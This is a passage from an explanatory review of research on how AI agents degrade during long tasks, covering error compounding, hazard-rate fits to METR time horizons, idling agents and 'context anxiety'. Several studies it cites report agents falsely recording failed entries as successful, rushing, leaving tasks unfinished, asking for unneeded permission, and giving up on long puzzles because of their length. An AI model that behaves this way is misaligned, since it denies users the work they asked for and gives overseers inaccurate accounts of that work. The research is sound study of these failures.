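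An agent can also learn from a mistake it has corrected. *When to Intervene* (2026) looked at errors that agents made after recovering from an earlier one without help. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when they were of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% when they were of a different type. This suggests that agents reuse fixes that worked, but some types of error may just be easier to fix, and those would turn up often in the same-type pairs.

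### One ability fails while another holds

Most tests give one score per step or per job, so they don't show which abilities are getting worse. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several abilities separately within the same run. Qwen3-8B, set to answer without reasoning, received 400 records one at a time, each with a short code and two whole numbers. It had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals and the sum of the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies stayed in its context. Serval did 20 runs on each of two machines.

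Serval measured errors as a hazard rate, meaning the chance of an error at the next step given no error of that type so far. The rate for duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first 200 steps to 0.011 afterwards, and the second machine gave almost the same result. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. On the first machine, the rate of errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step, with no clear trend.

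Spotting duplicates became harder as the run went on, so the sixfold rise in errors fails the test of constant difficulty and is not clear evidence of fatigue. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which can only occur late, and from false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. There was 1 false alarm in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 after it. By then the list held hundreds of codes, so there were more to confuse with a new one.

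Self-conditioning also doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate on the first machine still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These are very few errors, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in 20 of 20 runs on both machines. On the second machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 replies contained a wrong count. Any effect on copying and adding was far smaller, and the data are consistent with no effect. A list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors by about three quarters on the second machine, but it also broke the counter in every run. A designer who measured only duplicate errors would miss this failure.

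Serval then replaced the latest count in the model's history with one that was 10 too high, about 100 steps into each of 20 runs without added text. The model carried on from the wrong number in every run and never corrected it. When Serval repeated the true count before each later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

After the wrong number was planted, the model still correctly added one each time, but from a wrong starting point. Sinha's turn-by-turn score would count every one of those steps as right. This isn't self-conditioning, because the model did not get worse at counting. Like the clerk with the out-of-date price list, it was working from wrong information, and the remedy is to give it the right number.

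The correction has to be repeated, though, if the cause of the mistake remains. In a further experiment of 200 steps with the irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when a reminder of the true count was added each time, but in 19 of 20 when neutral text of the same length was added instead. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, 4 stayed correct to the end, 4 recovered for a while and relapsed, 5 never recovered, 1 recovered for fewer than five steps, and 1 ended too soon to judge.

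In these tests, the experimenter supplied a count that was certain to be right. An agent's harness could guarantee a record count in the same way, but it couldn't guarantee a statement about the cause of a bug. Serval tested one family of small models, without reasoning, on a single made-up job, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of how to separate abilities than as a guide to current agents.

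### Wrong turns in conversation

The evidence that reasoning models can also be led astray by their own output comes from conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in programming, database queries, tool use, school maths, table captioning and summarisation, and splits each instruction into pieces. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals one more fact per turn.

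The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. To check whether splitting the instruction had lost information, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one prompt. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those for the whole instruction, so lost information explains very little of the drop.

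Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, which let them separate a decline in ability from a decline in consistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16%, and the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. So the models kept most of their ability, but whether they used it depended on how the conversation went. Models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and built on that first answer instead of starting again. This happened even in two-turn conversations, which are far too short for length or hours of work to be the cause.

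The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others. The histories differ from those in Sinha's study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A past total in a running sum is a single number that a model can ignore, while a premature answer to an unclear request is a long draft full of assumptions that look like the user's requirements. Laban and colleagues found that the reasoning models' replies were about a third longer than the others', which left more room for assumptions.

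One comparison in the study comes close to isolating the harm done by the old conversation. The researchers let a conversation run its course, then repeated every fact in a final message. They did this on four of the tasks:

| How the model got the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one fresh prompt, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One at a time, in conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

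In the last row, as in the first, the model gets every fact in a single message. The earlier conversation above that message still lowers its score by 14 to 18 points.

The earlier conversation includes both the user's messages and the model's replies, so the comparison doesn't show which made the model do worse. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two by replaying finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". All five models they tested, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still did worse when given the task in pieces, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. But replacing the model's own replies raised the average score by only 0.027.

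That small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks marked simply right or wrong, the replacement turned 50.9% of the failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of the successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool use and fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier replies presumably contained code worth keeping. Some failures would have become successes on any second attempt, so Li and colleagues also replayed 40 conversations unedited with one model, Qwen3-14B. Removing the replies helped much more than retrying did. An agent's earlier replies can therefore mislead it, but they also contain work it can use, which is lost if all of them are removed.

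### When the damage is in the work

The problems described so far are in the agent's context, so a reset clears them, but mistakes in files remain after a reset. In both cases results get worse as the job goes on, so the two look the same from the outside.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found a decline of this second kind in agents that were not fatigued. They collected real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and sheet music, and wrote pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. If it made no mistakes, it would end up with the original ledger. After ten round trips (20 edits), the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average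 across all 19 models was 50%.

Each edit was a separate session in which the model received only the current documents and one instruction. It had no memory of earlier edits, even by the twentieth, so all of the accumulated decline was in the documents.

The figures for GPT-5.4 confirm that the later sessions were no more destructive. The first round trip preserved 94.3% of the content. If each later one had preserved the same share of what it received, 56% would have been left after ten, but 71.5% was left. When the researchers extended the chain to 100 edits, losses kept slowing but never stopped.

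Single runs rarely declined as steadily as the average suggests. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in one round trip, and editing between them was near-perfect. Better models had fewer of these failures and had them later. Editing with tools and code did not help the four models tested this way, although the researchers used a basic harness. Python was the exception among the 52 fields, because 17 of the 19 models completed the 20 edits to Python programs with practically no loss.

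Python code can still get worse in ways this test would miss, because a program may work while becoming harder to change. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program and then extended it several times to meet new requirements. The 36 projects had 196 stages in total. Each stage started a new session in which the agent saw the code but none of the earlier conversation.

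The researchers tracked two measures of declining code quality. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in its most complex functions, and verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Erosion increased in 77% of projects and verbosity in 75.5%. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, largely by pasting in near-identical blocks. From the first stage to the last, the average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2, and the share of programs that passed the tests of basic functionality fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages.

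Human-written code decays too, but less. Among 473 public Python projects, erosion increased in 53%. The agents' code eroded about five times as fast per stage as the human code per saved change. This comparison overstates the difference if a stage adds more code than a typical saved change. When agents were told to avoid bloated code, their code started cleaner but mostly decayed at the same rate as without the instructions.

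Bad early code probably contributed to the later failures in SlopCodeBench, but the later stages may also have been harder in themselves, and the benchmark has no comparison that separates the two effects. A control experiment could give one fresh agent a well-written program at stage six, give another the agent-written program, and measure how much better the first does. Also giving the well-written program to an agent that still has the old context would show how much of the decline comes from the agent and how much from the work.

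### Cleaning up the history but not the files

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments close to this design in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. Their results complicate the obvious remedy for self-conditioning, which is to edit mistakes out of the context so that they don't lead to more. If a mistake is still in the files, the record of it in the context may be the only warning the agent has.

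Researchers stopped agents partway through filling in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues, just after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point, and each model did this 319 times for each version of the agent's history. The score was the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct. With the history unedited, the score was 50%. It fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong value in the plan. It rose to 66% when they left the mistake visible and added a note that pointed it out and gave the right value.

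The note helped mostly because it contained the answer, which a real harness often wouldn't have. The rewritten history also contained the right answer but still did harm, and that result is more useful. A second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, found the same danger. After a change to a database had been undone, agents completed 45% of tasks when the history recorded the change as failed and 28% when it recorded the change as successful.

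Agents also create this mismatch on their own. Pakhomov and colleagues took their starting points from unedited runs in which agents declared the job finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully entered.

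## Does failure become likelier the longer an agent works?

If earlier text and mistakes degrade an agent's performance, its hazard rate (the chance that it fails at the next moment, given that it hasn't failed yet) should rise during a session, much as lapses become more frequent during the vigilance test.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but so would an agent with a constant error rate. Evidence of fatigue would have to come from the shape of the decline in success rate, and researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about it from the same data.

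### Time horizons

Most of the data come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the research organisation publishes its tests of AI agents. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

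The latest figures are from November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its older set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR still warns that horizons above 16 hours measured on that set are unreliable. The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The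 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

METR describes the time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A hazard rate calculated from these data is therefore a chance of failing per hour of human work, which an agent might finish in ten minutes.

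METR's tasks also exclude the kind of job that would show fatigue most clearly, a long run of similar items. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many agents could split them up. That makes sense for measuring ability, but the vigilance test uses such long runs to bring out fatigue in people.

### A constant hazard rate

The simplest account of METR's results came from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

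S(t) = e^(−λt)

Let h be the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Then e^(−λh) = 1/2, which gives λ = ln 2 ÷ h, and the formula becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. It gives the agent's horizon at any other success rate as well. For 80%, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

If a model with a 27-hour horizon followed this rule, it would complete 80% of tasks that take people about 8.7 hours, and 99% of tasks that take them about 23 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the model would complete 25% of 54-hour tasks and about 6% of 108-hour tasks.

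As with a constant error rate per step, none of this decline is fatigue. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at Monday's work has a 25% chance of succeeding at both Monday's and Tuesday's, even though under this model it starts Tuesday as fresh as it started Monday.

The half-life curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. From this, Ord's rule predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are. Ord explained the fit by proposing that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

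The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, they should have completed about 6% of 6-hour tasks and 0.4% of 12-hour ones, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord's paper understates this gap. It gives the predictions as 12.5% and 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when under his own rule the rate should be squared.

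### A falling hazard rate

To find out whether the hazard changes over a task, one can fit a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Its hazard rate at time t is (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1), where s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as it does in machine parts that wear out, and falls if k is below 1. For example, each time t doubles, the hazard rises by 41% if k is 1.5 and falls by 24% if k is 0.6.

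In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. These results changed Ord's mind, and by February he had concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life. He knew that an extra parameter always improves the fit, but he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He also noted that k had hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress was in the curve's other parameter, where improvement lowers the hazard at every point in a task.

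The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's time horizon. The formulas give these success rates for three workers with the same horizon:

| Length of task | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
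| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low k therefore helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. The figures for very short tasks are especially uncertain. METR's own curve and the Weibull curve differ by a factor of about 20 on the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. METR's curve fits slightly better. Ord slightly favours the Weibull, but calls horizons at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

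These fits don't rule out fatigue in agents, even though the failure rate falls over time, which is the reverse of what fatigue would produce. People have the lowest k of all, and they do get tired, so something other than the worker's condition must be affecting the curve. The fits therefore don't establish that an agent is safer once it has survived the first few hours of a task, or that stopping it then would be a mistake.

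### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Ruiqi Zhao, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, argues that the curve mixes changes during a task with differences between tasks. Demographers face the same problem because the frailest members of a population die first. The survivors are hardier on average, so the group's death rate can fall even though nobody in it is getting healthier.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 long tasks. Half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour.

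| Hours of work | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Hazard per hour, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 409 | 68 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 303 | 3 | 0.11 |

The combined hazard falls from 0.55 to about 0.23 in two hours, although the agent does not improve. The hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. Suppose instead that the agent tries many tasks of each length, as in METR's tests, and that half of the tasks at every length are hard. It would complete 64% of the one-hour tasks and 31% of the five-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of about 0.6, the value Ord described as typical of real agents.

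METR's tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks had all been equally hard for it, nearly all of them would have had mixed results.

Ord anticipated this problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper, where he wrote that averaging over easier and harder tasks would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. He added that the curve for people combines workers of different ability, whereas each AI model has its own curve. Combining abilities in this way could explain some or all of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6, which Ord wrote in a later post probably reflects a difference in how people and agents cope with long tasks.

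Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the curve's shape may come from this scale rather than from what happens to an agent while it works.

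Zhao proves a more general result, which assumes that each task has its own difficulty, that this difficulty multiplies the task's hazard throughout, and that long tasks are no more difficult in this sense than short ones. Under these assumptions, a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within each task. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, so even a precisely measured curve can't rule out an agent that gets steadily worse as it works.

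### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent on the same task several times, and Zhao uses these repeats to estimate how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If tasks of a given length were all equally hard for an agent, success on one run would not help predict the result of the next run of the same task. If some were easy and others hopeless, repeated runs of a task would usually have the same result. As Zhao notes, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

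The repeats also make it possible to estimate k within tasks. Two runs of a task carry twice the total hazard of one run. If the hazard is constant, a single run of a task twice as long also carries twice the hazard. The chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task should then equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, a single run accumulates that much hazard sooner, before two hours are up. In general,

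chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

With k = 2, for instance, the matching single task is 1.41 times as long, and with k = 0.5 it is four times as long.

When Zhao applied this method to METR's results, the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared, because none of the main analyses produced a 95% interval for k entirely below 1. The estimates tended to be above 1, which would mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. For the 20 models in the newer data that Zhao could use, the typical k was about 1.5. An anonymous paper, still under review, independently reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

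The evidence for a rising hazard depends on which data and tasks are used, though. Zhao looked most closely at the leading models, those with time horizons of at least 100 minutes. Runs launched together might agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared server fault, so the stricter analysis compared only runs launched at different times. In that analysis, the interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five leading models in METR's older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer data had an interval entirely above 1. Zhao doesn't know why the source of the human times makes such a difference.

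The method also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't confirm it because METR never runs the same task at two lengths. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and the result looks the same as a hazard that rises during each task.

### The same steps in a longer task

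Zhao tested the prefix assumption on a simple arithmetic task with 24-step and 48-step versions. The model is given a single starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it must multiply its current value by the next number in the first list, add the next number in the second, and report the result. For example, if the current value is 2 and the next numbers are 3 and 1, it should report 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The first 24 steps of each problem are the same in both versions.

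Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. It did better on those 24 steps in the short version for 65 problems, worse for 17 and equally well for 18.

Three more comparisons with this model, on two new sets of problems, showed drops of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was tested on longer problems because shorter ones didn't challenge it. Its performance on the first 48 steps dropped by 31.5 points when the task continued to step 96. The prefix assumption was wrong every time Zhao checked it.

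With the settings Qwen3-8B's developers recommend, the extra mistakes came late in the shared steps, with no difference in the first six. On steps 19 to 24, when all earlier steps were correct, the model failed 1.8% of the time if the task was about to end and 13.4% of the time if it had another 24 steps to go.

A tired worker does badly because of the work they have already done. By step 20, the model had reported no more values in the long version than in the short one, so fatigue doesn't obviously explain this gap. However, the model writes out its reasoning before giving its answers, so it may already have worked through many of the later steps by the time it reported the early ones.

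Zhao then measured the effect of each difference between the two versions separately. In one condition, the model received the full lists of 48 numbers but had to report only the first 24 values. The total drop on these problems was 9.5 points. Lengthening the lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, and having to report 48 values lowered it by another 1.3, which could easily be chance. An instruction to stop at 24 appeared to raise the score by 3.3 points.

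Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B's performance therefore came from the extra numbers in the prompt. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, far fewer than the thousands usually studied in long-context research. Zhao couldn't tell whether longer lists made the twentieth number harder to find or hurt performance by making the model write more, since its output was 1.42 times as long.

With gpt-oss-20b, longer lists again accounted for the largest part of the drop, 16.9 of the 31.5 points, but having to report more values accounted for another 11.4. Some of this came from 69 runs of the longest version that gave no readable answer. Even if Zhao had counted all 69 as correct, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

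These results weaken the case for a rising hazard in METR's data. An eight-hour software task may well give an agent a larger program to read than a one-hour task does, which would make even its first steps harder. It is unknown whether METR's longer tasks are like this. If they are, some of the apparent rise in hazard comes from the tasks rather than the agent's condition.

### The second half of a run

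Every step in Zhao's data has a known right answer, so we can also check directly whether failure becomes more likely within a run. This check doesn't need the prefix assumption. If the hazard stayed constant or fell, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the average success rate on all 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum. With gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, the shortfall was 13.2 points. Failure therefore became more likely as the run went on for at least some of the problems.

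The hazard may have risen partly because finding the fortieth number in a list is harder than finding the fourth. But it also rose in a version without lists, in which Zhao wrote out every sum in full and no sum depended on another. Qwen3-8B got every sum right in 99.9% of runs with 24 sums. In runs with 48, it got the first 24 right about 96% of the time, and Zhao's figures imply that it got all 48 right about 60% of the time.

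This resembles fatigue more closely than anything in METR's data, because the later sums were of the same kind as the earlier ones and the model made more mistakes on them. It may have lost its place or put less effort into each sum. It wrote an average of 54 tokens per sum when given 24 sums, and 48 tokens per sum when given 48. But reduced effort can't be the whole explanation, because in the version with lists the model wrote more per step on the longer task (195 tokens, against 144 on the shorter one) and still did worse.

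Zhao tested whether the later steps were harder in themselves by giving Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step problem, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate was between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about as low as in an ordinary 24-step problem. So the later steps were no harder, and starting fresh removed the extra failures. The new problem had shorter lists and contained none of the model's reasoning about the first half, but the experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped.

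The fresh start also included a value that was certain to be correct, whereas an agent halfway through a real job has only its own intermediate result, which may be wrong.

Zhao tested two open models, both small by current standards, on one kind of arithmetic. The models had no tools and got no feedback from an environment, so they were not working as agents. An agent with access to Python would solve these problems by writing a few lines of code. Error rates also varied between problem sets. On steps 19 to 24 of the short version, Qwen3-8B failed 1.8% of the time on one set and 5.4% on another, under the same settings.

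The question is still open for real agents, but better evidence would take little extra work to collect. Zhao suggests that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at one or more fixed checkpoints, and include tasks of different lengths that begin the same way. Running some of those tasks at two lengths would test the prefix assumption directly. METR already repeats its runs, so its main difficulty would be building long software tasks whose first hour is itself a complete task.

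## Do an agent's effort, character and goals change during a long session?

An agent can change during a session even if it makes no more mistakes than before. It may stop trying, hurry to finish, stop showing the character its developer trained it to have, or pursue a goal other than the one its user set.

The length of a session, or something in it, could cause an agent's effort, character or goals to change. A cap on length would help if length is the cause. Otherwise, it might interrupt an agent that was working well and leave the cause in place.

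### Agents with nothing to do

The most direct report of falling effort comes from agents that had no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents on a hilly simulated island for 30 hours. The agents could pick up, stack and throw twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. A file described each agent as curious and easily bored, but nobody gave the agents a goal. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the harness prompted it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

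After a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops. The harness already used compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so the session can continue, but this didn't solve the problem. Cloos and colleagues then reset each agent every hour, letting it keep its note files, and found that this helped.

This was a remark about getting the set-up to work. The paper doesn't report how many agents idled or for how long, and there was no control group without resets. In the main experiment, the island also returned to its starting state every hour, so an agent that had run out of things to build got a new world along with a new context. Either change could have made it more active.

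Some agents idled even with hourly resets. In hour 17, less than an hour into its current session, one agent arranged its blocks as a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the edge, and then answered each prompt to continue with a single full stop. Agents running on GPT-5.5 spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than those running on Claude Opus 4.7 under the same reset schedule.

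It is also hard to call this idling a degraded state, because an agent without a goal has nothing to get worse at. The loops may simply come from repetition in the context. Once it contains a dozen prompts to continue, each answered with a full stop, the most likely next reply is another full stop. That would be similar to self-conditioning, though nobody has tested it here.

A reset can't clear a habit that the agent has written into its notes. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and added advice not to waste time on it. Other agents climbed by jumping, but this one never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, because it read the note at the start of every new session. Another agent had wrongly noted that it should stack blocks by throwing them instead of placing them. When Cloos and colleagues deleted that belief from its files, it built significantly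 taller towers.

The notes did more good than harm. In one-hour tests with set goals, agents with 30 hours of notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty files. Each test began with a fresh context, so these results don't show what condition an agent would be in after 30 hours without a reset.

### Agents with a job to finish

Agents with a goal can stay active for more than a day. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents that took 27 hours and 14 minutes to defeat the game's final dragon. They wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times. This was a single successful run, so it doesn't show that agents usually keep at a job for that long.

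*RSI Arena* (2026) reports on ten agents that each had six days to train AI models and submit the best one. Seven ended their own sessions in the last 16 hours, one worked until the deadline, and another ran out of credit at hour 102. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped early, at hour 12, leaving 981 hours of computing time unused. The model it trained had just answered 59 of the 60 questions on the agent's own test correctly, so the agent probably stopped because it judged the job done. A harder test might have kept it working.

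Six of the ten final models came in the last 14 hours, so most agents were still producing models they preferred to their earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra put forward its final model at hour 43, although it kept training for the remaining four days. It may have become worse at finding improvements, or it may have already found the ones within its reach. Giving the project to a fresh copy of the agent at hour 43 would help distinguish between these explanations.

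### Context anxiety

Other agents rush to finish instead of idling. The best-known account is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The company found that Sonnet 4.5 tracked the room left in its context window. When the model estimated that it was near the end, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

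The engineers called this "context anxiety". The name describes behaviour and is no evidence that the model felt anything. They told the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early, but found that they had to repeat the reminder at the end. They got better results by switching on a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens and capping its use at 200,000. The model then worked normally.

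This comes close to an experiment that separates the effect of context length from that of the model's estimate of its limit. A context of 180,000 tokens fills 90% of a 200,000-token window but only 18% of a million-token one, so length can't explain why the model rushes only with the smaller window. However, Cognition gives no figures for the improvement, and the long-window version may have differed in other ways.

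Engineers at Anthropic saw the same behaviour when they used the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model to build whole applications. Compaction was not enough to stop it, so they had the harness reset the agent and hand over notes. The behaviour largely disappeared with the next model they used, Opus 4.5, which came out about two months after Sonnet 4.5, and they dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, calling the behaviour "gone" and the resets "dead weight".

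Later models still show traces of it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand over, or trims its own work when a session gets very long. This happens mostly when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide recommends hiding the countdown or telling the model it has ample room. Here again, information about the limit seems to affect the model more than the length of the text does.

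Fable 5 can also stop without good reason late in a long session. It may say it will run a command and then end its turn without running it, or ask for permission it doesn't need. Anthropic says that replying "continue" is enough to restart it. Because one word restarts the agent, it had not lost the ability to do the work. This fits motivational accounts of human fatigue better than accounts in which a resource runs out.

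The problem persists in the newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the models of late 2026, lists "finishing long tasks" and "caution that builds up" among the topics on which Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models. It also explains that Sonnet 4.5 was unusual because only it and Haiku 4.5 track their remaining context by design.

Other models have to guess how much context they have used. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three of them to estimate the length of prompts they had just received. GPT-5.4 came closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, the opposite of the error Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5. A model that underestimates how much context it has used should be less inclined to rush. Hints about the token count improved the estimates, especially when the hints appeared close to the question.

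### Giving up on a puzzle

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured something similar under controlled conditions. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Six models attempted 270 puzzles with up to 12 disks. A panel of other models picked out the answers in which a model wrote that the solution was too long for it.

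| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up, citing length |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Each puzzle was a separate request, so no earlier work could have degraded the models' performance. They gave up because of an estimate of the work ahead. Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the term "context anxiety", is near the bottom of the table, which suggests that refusing to write a long answer and rushing at the end of a long session are different problems, although both are called "context anxiety".

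The largest puzzles may have come closer to the models' token limits than Igbinedion and colleagues suggest. They say that all the puzzles fitted well within those limits, which were typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. But a twelve-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves, and listing them at ten tokens a move would take about 41,000 tokens, before any reasoning.

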